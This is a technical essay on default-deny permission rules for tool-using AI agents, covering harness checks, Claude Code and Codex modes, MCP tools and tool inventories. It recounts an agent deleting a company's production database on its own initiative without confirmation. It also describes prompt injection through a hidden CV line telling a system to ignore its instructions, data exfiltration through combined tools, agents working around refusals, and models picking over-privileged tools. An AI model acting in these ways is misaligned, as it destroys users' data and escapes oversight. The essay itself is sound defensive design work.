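# Default-deny permissions for AI agents that use tools, and the case of mouse and keyboard control

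## How an AI agent's actions are approved or refused

An AI agent is software in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions on a computer, such as reading files, running commands, sending messages or clicking buttons. The model only produces text, so it acts through tools, which are functions it can ask to have run. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes agents as models that call tools repeatedly in a loop on a user's behalf. The harness is the ordinary program around the model that receives its requests, checks them and carries out those it allows. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's Codex each have a harness with a permission layer that decides which requests to run, which to hold for a person's decision and which to refuse.

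Whoever sets up that layer writes rules for the actions they can foresee, but eventually the agent requests something the rules don't cover. For example, a colleague may have connected it to a calendar after the rules were written, when they deal only with files and commands. The harness can run the request, ask a person, or refuse it. Running it turns an oversight in the rules into a permission. Refusing it may stop the agent halfway through legitimate work because one line is missing from a settings file. Asking helps only if someone is available and reads the question before answering.

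### The path of one tool call

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel Thursday's planning meeting. The harness sends the model this message together with a list of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is one request to run one tool with given arguments. In Anthropic's programming interface a tool call is a small block of JSON, a text format for structured data:

```json
{
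  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01A",
  "name": "mcp__calendar__delete_event",
  "input": { "event_id": "planning-thursday" }
}
```

Nothing has happened to the calendar yet. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything on its own; it emits the request and stops, and other code has to do the work. In outline, the harness handles the request like this:

```python
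def handle(call):
    verdict = match_rules(call.name, call.input) or FALLBACK
    if verdict == "ask":
        verdict = ask_person(call)      # returns "allow" or "deny"
    if verdict == "allow":
        return run_tool(call.name, call.input)
    return error("The permission layer refused this call")
```

The harness compares the tool's name and arguments with its rules. If a rule matches, that rule determines the verdict. Otherwise, the harness uses the fallback verdict that the designer chose. The design question above is what value to give `FALLBACK`.

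The calendar function runs only after an "allow". The harness then sends the outcome back to the model in a result block with the same identifier as the request, so the model can match them. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* also describes an error flag for failed calls, which a harness can use to report a refusal and the reason for it. The model receives the refusal as input and may look for another way to do the job, or tell the user that it could not. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, and the harness must check permission in every round.

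Clicks and keystrokes go through the same process as other tool calls. Computer use means controlling a graphical desktop through screenshots, mouse actions and keystrokes. Anthropic publishes a ready-made tool definition for it, but the developer's program, or harness, carries out the actions. The model requests a click at a point on the screen, and the harness either performs it or does not. A harness that can hold back a shell command can therefore also hold back a click, if someone has programmed it to.

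Tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as its hosted web search and code execution, are an exception to this path. Their work is usually complete before the response reaches the developer's program, so a check in that program comes too late. These tools have to be controlled earlier, by choosing whether to enable them at all.

### Rules, verdicts and unnamed tools

A permission rule is an entry that matches some tool calls and gives them one of three verdicts: allow, ask or deny. In Claude Code a rule consists of a tool's name, with an optional pattern in parentheses that narrows it to certain uses, as Anthropic sets out in the product's documentation. A short settings file might contain these:

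```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Read", "Bash(git status *)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "deny":  ["Bash(sudo *)"]
  }
}
```

Bash is the tool that runs shell commands. Under these rules the agent may read files and check the state of a code repository without asking. It needs a person's approval before it publishes code, and the harness blocks commands that begin with `sudo`, the usual way to run something with administrator rights.

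None of the four rules matches the request to delete Thursday's meeting. The calendar function is an unnamed tool, meaning one that the agent can call but no permission rule mentions. Under a default-deny design, the harness's fallback verdict is to refuse the call. Default-ask refers the call to a person, and default-allow runs it. In older computer security terms, an allow-list states what may run, and the harness refuses everything else or refers it to a person. A deny-list states what may not run and permits everything else, so relying on a deny-list alone amounts to default-allow, even if unintentionally.

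In Claude Code, a tool left off the allow rules stays available to the agent, according to Anthropic's guide for developers who build on the same harness. If a call to that tool needs approval, the outcome depends on the permission mode, a session-wide setting for calls the rules leave undecided. The same rules can therefore produce different outcomes for the calendar request. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user. In `dontAsk` mode it refuses without asking, and in `bypassPermissions` mode it runs the call, as it does nearly every call that no rule denies.

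In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews the action in place of a person. According to Anthropic, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. For many users, who may never have opened the settings, the classifier therefore decides when no rule does. Scripts that run Claude Code without a person present start in Manual mode instead. Because nobody is there to ask, the harness denies any call that needs approval and has not received it from a rule or the developer's own code, so default-ask becomes default-deny.

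Many tools that no rule names reach an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets outside servers offer tools to agents. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*), and its latest version is dated 28 July 2026. The prefix `mcp__calendar__` in the example marks a tool from an MCP server called "calendar". The specification allows a server to change the tools it offers over time, so a rule list that covered every tool when it was written can become incomplete without anyone editing it. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and it prescribes no particular way for users to interact with tools. It does require clients to distrust the labels that servers use to describe how their own tools behave, unless the labels come from a trusted server.

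### Instructions and enforcement

People often govern an agent by telling it what not to do, in the opening prompt or in a file of standing instructions. Such an instruction is part of the text the model uses to work out its next step, so it can make an unwanted tool call less likely but cannot block one. A permission rule applies to the call itself, after the model has produced it, and gives the same result regardless of the model's reasoning. Anthropic states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules, and that instructions affect what the model attempts but not what Claude Code allows.

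Christodorescu and colleagues explain that security engineers try to rest a system's safety on a small core of predictable components, such as the processor feature that stops a computer from executing data as code. In an agent, that core includes the model, whose behaviour is probabilistic. Even if a model is trained never to do something, whether it complies depends on the inputs and the context. A checker that correctly refuses 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and an attacker can search for those failures. They doubt that anyone can build provable defences on a probabilistic core, and recommend enforcement by predictable mechanisms outside the model.

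An instruction can also be lost when a conversation grows too long for the model to take in and the harness condenses the earlier part, a step known as compaction. Anthropic warns that a limit typed into the conversation is not stored as a rule and that compaction can remove it. Until then, the classifier in auto mode applies such limits. For example, it blocks attempts to publish code if the user has written "don't push". Anthropic advises using a deny rule for a hard guarantee. The classifier is a model, and the company says that auto mode reduces the number of permission prompts but does not guarantee safety.

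A rule that firmly approves or refuses an action helps only if it describes the right thing. A Bash rule in Claude Code matches the text of a command, so it may not match a differently worded command that starts the same program. Anthropic tells users not to treat such a rule as a security boundary around the program.

### What the agent can touch and when it must ask

*Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides from the University of Texas at Austin, reduces permission systems to two questions that students should settle separately and deliberately: what the agent can touch and when it must ask. A boundary settles the first by setting limits on files, network and accounts that hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. An approval policy settles the second by determining which actions pause for a human decision.

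Codex has a separate setting for each. Its sandbox mode sets the boundary. A sandbox is a set of limits on files and network that the operating system enforces on a running process. Its approval policy determines when Codex stops to ask. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists combinations of the two, including these:

| Codex setting | What the agent can touch | When it must ask |
|---|---|---|
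| Auto preset | Reads files; edits and runs commands in the workspace; no network | Before editing outside the workspace or using the network |
| Read-only, on request | Reads files | Before editing, running commands or using the network |
| Read-only, never ask | Reads files | Never |
| Full access | No sandbox | Never |

How often an agent asks for permission is a poor guide to how much damage it can do. The user sees no prompts in either of the last two rows, but in one the agent cannot change any files, while in the other nothing in Codex stops it from changing all of them.

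Claude Code mixes the two more. Its permission rules cover both questions at the level of tool calls, while its sandbox for shell commands is a separate feature that is off by default, according to UT Austin. A rule that blocks the agent's file tools from a folder does not stop a running script from opening that folder itself. For that protection, Anthropic refers users to the operating system's limits.

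A boundary has the opposite weakness, since it allows wanted and unwanted actions alike inside the permitted area. An agent that may write to a project folder can also wreck the project. A sandbox around shell commands doesn't protect Thursday's meeting, because the deletion happens on a calendar provider's server under a valid login. The login's permissions set the boundary there.

Operating systems have begun to treat agents as a separate case. In October 2026 Apple warned developers about agents that request Full Disk Access, a macOS permission that gives access to nearly everything on the computer. According to BGR's *The Reason Apple Doesn't Want You Handing Your Mac's Full Disk Access*, a test version of macOS 27.3 adds controls that let owners limit an app to a particular folder.

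### Mistakes and planted instructions

Some unwanted actions are the model's own mistakes, such as misreading a vague request, guessing at a fact it could have looked up, or removing an obstacle by drastic means. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why these mistakes are hard to rule out in advance. The developer of an ordinary app knows what the code is for and can request permissions to match. An agent has no fixed code to examine, only a task in plain language, which is often incomplete. Their example is a request to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box, but nobody could have written a policy limiting it to that part of the user's account before the user typed the request.

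Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that in April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company. The agent had run into mismatched credentials and decided on its own to fix them. It deleted the data in nine seconds with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said that the agent's access token was meant for routine work and that the company had not realised it could reach the production system. According to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*, no person had to confirm the deletion.

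*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) says the agent had been instructed not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. The wording that Gizmodo quotes is narrower. It concerns commands to git, the version-control program, and would not obviously cover a database at a cloud provider. The instruction did not prevent the deletion. Press coverage emphasized the agent's written confession that it "should have asked you first". That is weak evidence of what went wrong, since a model generates an explanation of its own conduct the same way it generates any other text. The token and the missing confirmation are better evidence, although they too rest largely on Crane's account.

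Unwanted actions can also result from prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This can work because a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in separation between instructions and data. Databases have such a separation, which developers can use to prevent an older attack, SQL injection. David C thinks prompt injection may never have an equally complete remedy, and advises designers to assume the worst case,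 in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. Filtering out every instruction the agent reads would not work because, as Christodorescu and colleagues observe, agents are often supposed to act on what they read, such as a tool's documentation.

A request to delete Thursday's meeting looks the same whether the user wanted it, the model confused two dates, or a hidden line in an invitation prompted it. The harness usually cannot distinguish these cases, and it does not need to. If no rule covers the calendar tool, the fallback verdict applies to all three.

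## Why refusing whatever is not named is the safer default

The argument for refusing by default comes from the security of shared computers. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for machines on which many people kept their files. One of these, which they call fail-safe defaults, denies a program access unless something grants it. They credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

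A protection system has to prevent all unauthorized use. To prove that it does, its designer would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat, which nobody manages for a large system. Some parts will get too little thought, so the designer should choose in advance how the system will treat those parts.

Refusing by default also makes omissions in a rule list easier to notice. Suppose someone writing the list forgets the calendar. If the harness refuses unlisted calls, a user who asks the agent to cancel Thursday's meeting soon learns that it can't, and complains or adds a rule. If the harness runs unlisted calls, the agent cancels the meeting as the user wished, and the user doesn't learn that it could have deleted every other meeting too. The omission remains until an unwanted call occurs. Saltzer and Schroeder observe that a mistake in a mechanism that grants access tends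 to cause a refusal, which people detect quickly, while a mistake in a mechanism that excludes access tends to let the request through, a failure that "may go unnoticed in normal use".

Refusing by default exposes a forgotten permission when somebody complains, but the omission can go unnoticed if the model works around the refusal without mentioning it. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, lists 30 decisions that a harness builder has to make, based on building one harness, Crewroom, and testing ten others. Joshi warns that a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds, so the refusal should state who or what refused and that the action did not happen. The harness should also show the refusal to a person, or at least write it to a log that a person reads.

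### The fallback verdict stated formally

Let *T* be the set of tools the agent can call, *N* the tools that the rules cover, *r* the verdicts that the rules give, and *d* the fallback verdict. Then:

```
verdict(t) = r(t)   if t is in N
verdict(t) = d      if t is in T but not in N
```

The rule writer controls *N* and *r*, but *T* can grow without the writer's involvement, for instance when an MCP server adds a tool. Every new tool falls under the second line until someone edits the rules. So *d* alone governs tools the writer did not foresee, and making *r* stricter does not affect them.

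Real rules match calls, including their arguments, so a rule for `git status` decides some shell calls and leaves the others to *d*. A tool therefore belongs in *N* only if the rules decide every call to it. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that developers can build into their own programs. It defines the check as a function of the tool, its arguments, the current state and the policy that returns ALLOW, PROMPT or DENY. Such a function returns a result for every call, so a harness always has a fallback verdict, even if its designer never thought about one.

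Some designers fix the value of *d* in the rule language itself. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses a language called Cedar for policies on agents. Cedar returns DENY if no policy matches a request. It also returns DENY if any policy forbids the request, even when another permits it.

The same choice comes up within a single tool. A harness that runs simple shell commands without asking needs a definition of "simple". Joshi compares listing unsafe syntax, which lets any new form of command run, with listing a few safe forms, which sends any new form to a person. Listing safe forms causes more approval requests.

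### Ten tools, seven of them covered

Suppose an agent has ten tools, and its rules cover seven of them. The rules let it read files, search files and search the web, and require a person's approval before it writes or edits a file, runs a shell command or fetches a page. No rule covers the other three tools, which are a calendar, email sending, and mouse and keyboard control.

Then an update to a connected MCP server adds a contacts tool and a payments tool, and nobody edits the rules.

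| Fallback verdict | Tools that run unasked | Tools that wait for a person | Tools the harness refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default-allow | 6, then 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Default-ask | 3 | 7, then 9 | 0 |
| Default-deny | 3 | 4 | 3, then 5 |

Under default-allow, the agent can send email, change the calendar and operate the desktop without asking, and after the update it can also make payments. Eight tools now run without asking, but whoever wrote the rules considered only three of them. Under the other two defaults, the number stays at three until someone decides to allow more.

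Suppose the author changes all seven verdicts to deny. Under default-allow, the agent can no longer read a file, but it can still send email, delete meetings, click anything on the screen and pay people. Even a list that denies everything it names has no effect on tools outside the three classes.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) found a gap of this kind in ChatGPT, one of five agents they tested in May and June 2026 to see how each applied its user's permission settings. In chat mode, ChatGPT required explicit approval for every action that a permission setting covered. In agent mode, where the model controls a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions for the browser, and the agent freely did things there that needed approval elsewhere, such as opening Gmail. The product may have changed since, and they could test it only from the outside.

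A sandbox can have the same gap. Joshi describes operating-system limits that apply to the commands a harness launches but not to the harness's own tools for reading, searching and uploading files, which run inside the harness. Joshi requires that stored logins stay hidden from both the commands and the tools, and Crewroom did not meet this requirement.

Rules based on an action's consequences, rather than on classes of tools, also leave gaps. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 35 people without software backgrounds write rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. Each person then supervised a simulated day in which an assistant took 18 scripted actions. Five of the 18 belonged to none of the four kinds and ran automatically. This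 did no harm, because the script put all seven actions that went beyond the user's request under one of the rules. With a real agent, there is no such guarantee. For real tools, Yan built a separate program that sends a call to a person if no rule matches it.

However, a fallback verdict can't correct a rule that matches wrongly. Yan's program uses a language model to sort tools into categories by name and description. When Yan simulated a ban on each category in turn, 14% of the tools that should have been stopped got through. Sending the model's low-confidence answers to a person reduced this to 11%. In the remaining cases, the model was confident in the wrong category, so the fallback never applied.

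### Asking compared with refusing

Default-ask and default-deny let the same number of tools run without asking. With default-ask, the protection for unnamed tools depends on the person who answers. In Yan's simulation, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Under those rules, they later received 199 requests to approve an action that went beyond the task, and they approved 133. Denying instead of asking would have blocked all 199 actions, along with any legitimate action under the same rules. The participants were handling an imaginary person's affairs, which may have made them less careful than they would be with their own money. But if people approve requests this readily, particularly when they get too many, default-ask protects much less than the table suggests.

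Default-ask cannot work as intended when nobody is present, because the agent would wait forever for an answer. Joshi's rule for unattended runs is that the harness immediately refuses anything it would otherwise ask about and tells the model that nobody is there. Claude Code does much the same when a script runs it. Default-ask is reasonable for someone at the keyboard who is still finding out which tools the rules have missed, but an agent that runs overnight needs default-deny.

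### What default-deny costs

Someone has to work out which tools the agent needs. The GitLab request showed that the narrowest sufficient set of permissions depends on the task, and Christodorescu and colleagues note that the task can change during a conversation. After the comment, the user may ask for a summary of the issue, which requires different access. Working out the permissions again whenever the task changes is secure, but an agent that restarts with an empty context loses what it had learned.

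A list of permitted tools doesn't have to fit each task that closely. It has to name the tools people need for their ordinary work with the agent. The harness already has the full list of tools, because it sends their definitions to the model, and reviewing ten tools doesn't take long. Writing a deny-list takes longer, because its author must think of every harmful use of every tool, including tools that nobody has written yet.

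People discover some needed permissions only when something breaks. Joshi reports that a sandbox that denies by default breaks name lookup (finding the address behind a website's name), databases and the connections that container software uses. A sandbox that allows by default breaks little but has many security holes.

If nobody knows which tools an agent uses, the harness can log calls before it starts enforcing the list. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how to do this in AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents. AgentCore's policy engine denies by default, but an administrator can have it record its decision on each call without enforcing it. The administrator can then check the log for calls the policy would have refused and permit the legitimate ones before turning on enforcement.

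AgentCore can also test a single new policy while the existing ones stay in force. It counts the requests whose outcome the new policy would have changed. If that count stays at zero, enforcing the policy will not block current traffic. AgentCore also counts incomplete evaluations, which make a zero in the first count less conclusive.

While the engine only records calls, its fallback verdict is in effect "allow", so the trial should run on test accounts or an isolated machine and have an end date. The log will miss a tool that people use once a quarter. It may also include a call that resulted from a planted instruction. Somebody has to read the entries, because a script that turned every entry into an allow rule would permanently allow that call.

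Logging can't permanently replace refusal. Saltzer and Schroeder considered systems that record breaches instead of preventing them, and observed that a clever attacker can remove both the signs of damage and the record of tampering. Even with an accurate log, people find out about an email only after its recipient has read it.

Default-deny can also leave tasks half done. An agent that is allowed to use the calendar but not email could cancel Thursday's meeting and then be unable to tell the guests, who would have been better off if it had done nothing. The harness can avoid much of this by leaving refused tools out of the list it sends to the model, so that the model can tell the user at the outset that it has no way to write to the guests. But then no refusal appears in the log, and a permission someone forgot to grant is noticed only if the model mentions it.

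Unattended jobs need more preparation because people have to redesign them to run without asking for permission. Joshi considers letting such jobs edit project files and run read-only commands while the harness refuses anything it would normally ask about. The owner then has to write allow rules for any other action the job needs. The most permissive mode needs no setup, but it gives a scheduled task full use of the shell and the network, even when the task reads a page with planted instructions.

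A wrong refusal usually just delays the task, since the user can add a rule and run it again, but a wrong approval may let the agent do something that can't be undone. Delay can also do harm, for example if an agent's job is to shut down a failing machine. In that case the shutdown tool belongs on the allow-list, and its owner should test it before relying on it.

The most serious objection to default-deny is that people will switch the checks off. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, warn that people tend to disable or never adopt security mechanisms that are too burdensome. Saltzer and Schroeder had already made ease of use one of their eight principles for a similar reason.

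For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 20.6% said they approve by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee sometimes goes straight to bypassing permissions. These are reactions to being asked, so they count more heavily against default-ask than against default-deny. A refusal doesn't interrupt the user for an answer, but a user who is refused at a bad moment can also decide to bypass permissions.

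The ten-tool example shows roughly how often checks can be switched off before default-deny lets more tools run unasked than default-allow. Default-deny lets three tools run unasked with checks on and all ten with checks off, compared with six under default-allow. If a share *p* of sessions runs with checks off, default-deny lets 3 + 7*p* tools run unasked on average, which exceeds six once *p* passes 3/7, or about 43%. After the update, the comparison is between 3 + 9*p* and eight, and the break-even share rises to 5/9, or about 56%. The estimate is crude because it counts a file search and a payment alike. It also assumes that nobody switches off the checks under default-allow, where four tools still wait for approval. Including sessions where people do would raise the break-even share further.

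A refusal is less annoying if the user can easily fix it, for example when the message names the missing rule and lets the user add it in one step. Joshi requires the harness to save these added rules where the model cannot write in any mode, so that the agent cannot extend its own permissions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, when a policy would withhold personal information from a task, the agent could ask the user for an explicit justification instead of refusing.

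Anthropic also lets administrators block `bypassPermissions`, the Claude Code mode that skips permission prompts. Where the mode remains available, allow rules have no effect in it but deny rules still block, according to Anthropic. Explicit deny rules for the most dangerous tools are therefore worth writing even under default-deny, which already refuses those tools, because the rules will still apply if someone turns the mode on.

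### Where default-allow is defensible

Default-allow is reasonable when the agent can't reach anything worth protecting. The usual case is a disposable machine, such as a container or virtual machine, that holds copies of a few files and no credentials. Anthropic advises people to use `bypassPermissions` only in isolated environments of this kind, where Claude Code cannot cause damage. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* adds that isolation matters most when the agent works with fewer prompts or unattended. Practitioners seem to agree, since 82.2% of the respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

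Deleting a virtual machine does not recover data that has already left it. Joshi points out that if the machine's network is open, hiding secrets from the agent is the only protection against it sending them out. A virtual machine that holds a company's unpublished source code also needs a restricted network, even if it will exist for only an hour.

Whoever sets up the machine must still decide, during setup, what the agent may reach. Anything they leave out is unavailable, so the arrangement is default-deny at the edge of the machine and default-allow within it. Saltzer and Schroeder treated their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. They saw a violation as a symptom of possible trouble, which the designer should either account for or show to be unimportant.

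Moving the ten-tool agent to a disposable machine addresses the risk from the file and shell tools, but not from the calendar and email tools, which act on a provider's servers. Their owner should disconnect those tools or keep them under default-deny.

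## Listing every tool the agent has, including those no rule names

The ten-tool example assumed that someone knew there were ten tools. People who write rules mostly know the tools they have seen the agent use, and their rules already cover those. To find the rest, they need an inventory, a table with one row for each tool the agent can call. They start with the list of tools the model actually receives, then record what each tool can reach, whether anyone can undo its effects, and which rule, if any, covers it.

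### Getting the list the model receives

The most reliable list of an agent's tools is in the request that the harness sends to the model, because it contains the tool definitions. A developer who controls the harness can log a request and read the names from it. Asking the agent is easier but less exact. According to Anthropic, Claude Code answers with a conversational summary, while its `/mcp` command gives the exact names of MCP tools.

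A product's published tool list may not match the tools in a given session, because those depend on the installation. In Claude Code, they depend on the provider, the platform and the settings. According to Zed's *Tools*, the tools in Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, vary with the model provider, the version and the agent profile, a setting that selects which tools are available. Each configuration in use therefore needs its own inventory.

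One logged request may not list every tool. Anthropic's *Tools reference* describes `ToolSearch`, which finds and loads deferred tools, whose definitions Claude Code holds back until the model looks for them. The agent can therefore call tools that were missing from its first request. The *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification (2026) also allows a server to send its tool list in several pages and to offer different tools to different logins. A script that collects the list has to request every page, using the agent's own login and not an administrator's.

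With the names collected, a few lines of code can compare them with the rules and with the last inventory:

```python
names = {tool["name"] for tool in sent + deferred}
for name in sorted(names):
    status = "" if name in inventory else "NEW"
    print(name, coverage(name, rules), status)
```

`coverage` returns "all", "some" or "none", depending on how many of a tool's calls the rules decide. It returns "none" for a tool that no rule names. The "some" case is easy to overlook, for example when the shell's only rule is about `git status`.

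Claude Code drops a tool from the model's list when a deny rule names the whole tool. The inventory should keep a row for it anyway, since the tool comes back if someone deletes the rule.

### Recording reach and reversibility

A tool's reach depends heavily on the login behind it. The PocketOS agent deleted a production database with a token that the company had meant for routine work, so the inventory should name the account each tool uses and what that account may do. It should also describe the worst call the tool accepts and not the usual one. Part of the inventory for the ten-tool agent, after the update that added payments, might look like this:

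| Tool | What it can reach | Can anyone undo the effect? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | Every file the user's account can open | Reading changes nothing | Allow |
| Run shell commands | Files, network, installed programs | Often not | Ask |
| Calendar | Every event in the account | Sometimes, if the provider keeps deleted events | None |
| Send email | Anyone with an address | No | None |
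| Mouse and keyboard | Nearly anything the user can do on the screen | Depends on the application | None |
| Payments | The connected bank account | Rarely | None |

No rule covers email or payments, the two tools whose effects are hardest to undo. Mouse and keyboard control is the broadest tool on the list because it can operate any application the user has open.

A read-only tool changes nothing itself, but another tool can send out the data it reads. The developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a session in which an agent can read private data, takes in content from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside. An attacker who controls some of that content may be able to make the agent send out the private data. Model Context Protocol (2026) cites a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that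 runs code on the user's machine. No single tool in that chain is enough for the attack, and users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the danger depends on which tools are available together in a session.

An inventory can show this if it records, yes or no, whether each tool can read private data, take in text from strangers, and send data out. In the example, the calendar contains both private data and text from strangers, since anyone can send an invitation, and email can send data out. Together, these two tools have all three abilities, though no rule mentions either one.

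### How unnamed tools arise

Many tools that no rule names come from MCP servers that change which tools they offer. A server can notify the harness of a change, but only if it supports such notices and the harness has subscribed to them. Otherwise, the harness detects the change the next time it fetches the list. In either case, nobody has reviewed the new tool when it first appears in the list.

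A broad allow rule can make this worse. In Claude Code, the allow rule `mcp__puppeteer__*` approves every tool from the server called "puppeteer", including any the server adds later, so it works as default-allow for that server. Claude Code limits the effect by accepting a wildcard in an allow rule only after the name of a specific server. It skips an allow rule for `mcp__*`, which would cover all servers. A deny rule can use that pattern to block every MCP tool.

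Plugins, which bundle extensions for installation, give the servers they contain longer names. If a plugin called "my-plugin" contains a server called "database-tools", its tools begin with `mcp__plugin_my-plugin_database-tools__`. Rules for the same server installed directly use a different prefix, so the owner has to rewrite them for the plugin. Since October 2026 Claude Code has also supported mods, extensions that can add tools and take part in permission decisions. According to Anthropic, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule blocks, unless the machine has administrator-managed settings or the user is logged in with a Team or Enterprise account. The inventory should therefore list installed mods.

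Product updates add tools that nobody chose to install. *Claude Code Tools* (2025), a developer's capture of what the model received on 9 December 2025, contains 18 tools. By September 2026 Anthropic listed more than 40, though a session may not have all of them. Several run without the user's approval even in Manual mode, including `CronCreate`, which schedules a prompt for later in the session, and `RemoteTrigger`, which creates and runs routines on Anthropic's website. In Manual mode, a tool that no rule mentions may therefore need the user's approval or may run immediately.

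An update can also extend a tool already in the inventory. `SendMessage` lets one agent write to another, and since Claude Code 2.1.224 it can also reach the user's other sessions, including some on other machines. The tool's name did not change, so comparing tool names would not reveal the change. The owner should record the product version in the inventory and read the release notes after each update.

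Subagents are helpers that an agent starts for part of a task, with their own context and often their own tools. Claude Code's `Agent` tool, which starts them, needs no permission in Manual mode, though a rule such as `Agent(Explore)` can control a particular subagent. Each subagent needs its own rows in the list. Otherwise the main agent may appear to have no access to email when it can start a subagent that does.

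Agents that only exchange files or messages can also extend one another's reach. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to check for this at the design stage. The method links one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can message each other, provided that their combined permissions span enough of the organisation to pass a threshold the security team sets. It then counts the permissions of every agent along those links as part of the starting agent's reach. Parisel treats messages as running both ways because a helper's reply can carry planted instructions back to the agent that started it. The method identifies possible failures but doesn't measure actual ones. Even so, a column listing which other agents each agent can influence takes little work to fill in.

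A product may have several tools for the same work. In Claude Code, `Bash`, `PowerShell` and `Monitor` can all run commands. Sorting the inventory by what tools do, rather than by name, groups these three so the rule writer can decide about them together.

### Cowork's shell and web tools

A rule that names one tool can miss a second tool that does the same work. In Cowork, which runs in Anthropic's Claude Desktop app, Claude runs shell commands through `mcp__workspace__bash` instead of `Bash`, and fetches web pages through `mcp__workspace__web_fetch` instead of `WebFetch`. If Claude Code compared only the names, a company's ban on `Bash` across all its machines would not apply in Cowork.

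Anthropic closed this gap for deny rules. If a rule denies the whole `Bash` or `WebFetch` tool, Claude Code also applies it to Cowork's version, and the refusal message includes the Cowork tool's name. Allow rules don't carry over, so a rule that approves `Bash` never approves `mcp__workspace__bash`.

The difference makes sense for the same reason default-deny does. If two tools are less alike than the designer thought, carrying over a deny rule causes an unnecessary refusal, which somebody notices, while carrying over an allow rule could let commands run in a setting the rule's author never considered.

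Anthropic describes this treatment only for deny rules that name the whole tool, so a rule that blocks particular commands, such as `Bash(sudo *)`, may not hold in Cowork. The treatment also covers only the tool names that Anthropic has connected, so a shell tool from another company's MCP server needs its own rule.

### Safety hints from MCP servers

A server can attach four hints to each tool that describe its behaviour. Model Context Protocol assigns each a default value, which applies if the server leaves the hint out:

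| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite things, not just add them | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside parties, as a web search does | true |

The defaults are worst-case assumptions, so a harness that follows them treats an unlabelled calendar tool as one that may delete events and contact outsiders. But Model Context Protocol acknowledged in March 2026 that many servers ship without hints and that harnesses differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

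A server writes its own hints, and nothing in the protocol checks whether they are true, so a hint cannot serve as a permission. A tool marked read-only can still delete files. When the project first discussed the idea, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a harness could use a flag it could not trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that harnesses should ignore hints from untrusted servers. The project compromised by calling every label a hint, telling harnesses to distrust hints by default, and letting each harness decide how much weight to give them. The current schema is worded more strictly and advises never basing decisions about tool use on hints from an untrusted server.

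Deciding which servers to trust is the weak point. The project reports that most harnesses trust a server because it is installed. If such a harness also skips the approval request for tools labelled read-only, the server's label works like an allow rule the user never wrote.

Even an accurate hint doesn't restrict what a tool can do. To guarantee that a tool can't send data out, the project recommends network controls or a sandbox. Hints are still useful for filling in the inventory. A warning that a tool is destructive can be accepted from anyone, since the worst result is an extra approval request, but a claim that a tool only reads needs checking against the provider's documentation or the login's permissions.

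### Agents that use more than the task needs

An inventory would matter less if models reliably chose the narrowest tool for each job. In 2026 two research groups tested whether they do.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 scenarios in eight fields, such as databases, healthcare and business. Each scenario gave the model a task and six simulated tools that could all do it, three with narrow permissions and three with broader ones. For a question about a calendar, a narrow tool might read only the calendar, while a broader one could also open email and files. Two other models and then human reviewers checked that the tools were sufficient, and the researchers discarded scenarios where a narrow tool was not. The researchers also made calls to the narrow tools fail with temporary faults, such as connection errors, and watched for up to five turns. A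 model failed the test if it used a broader tool while a narrow one remained untried.

Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest failure rates were 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, both small models. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

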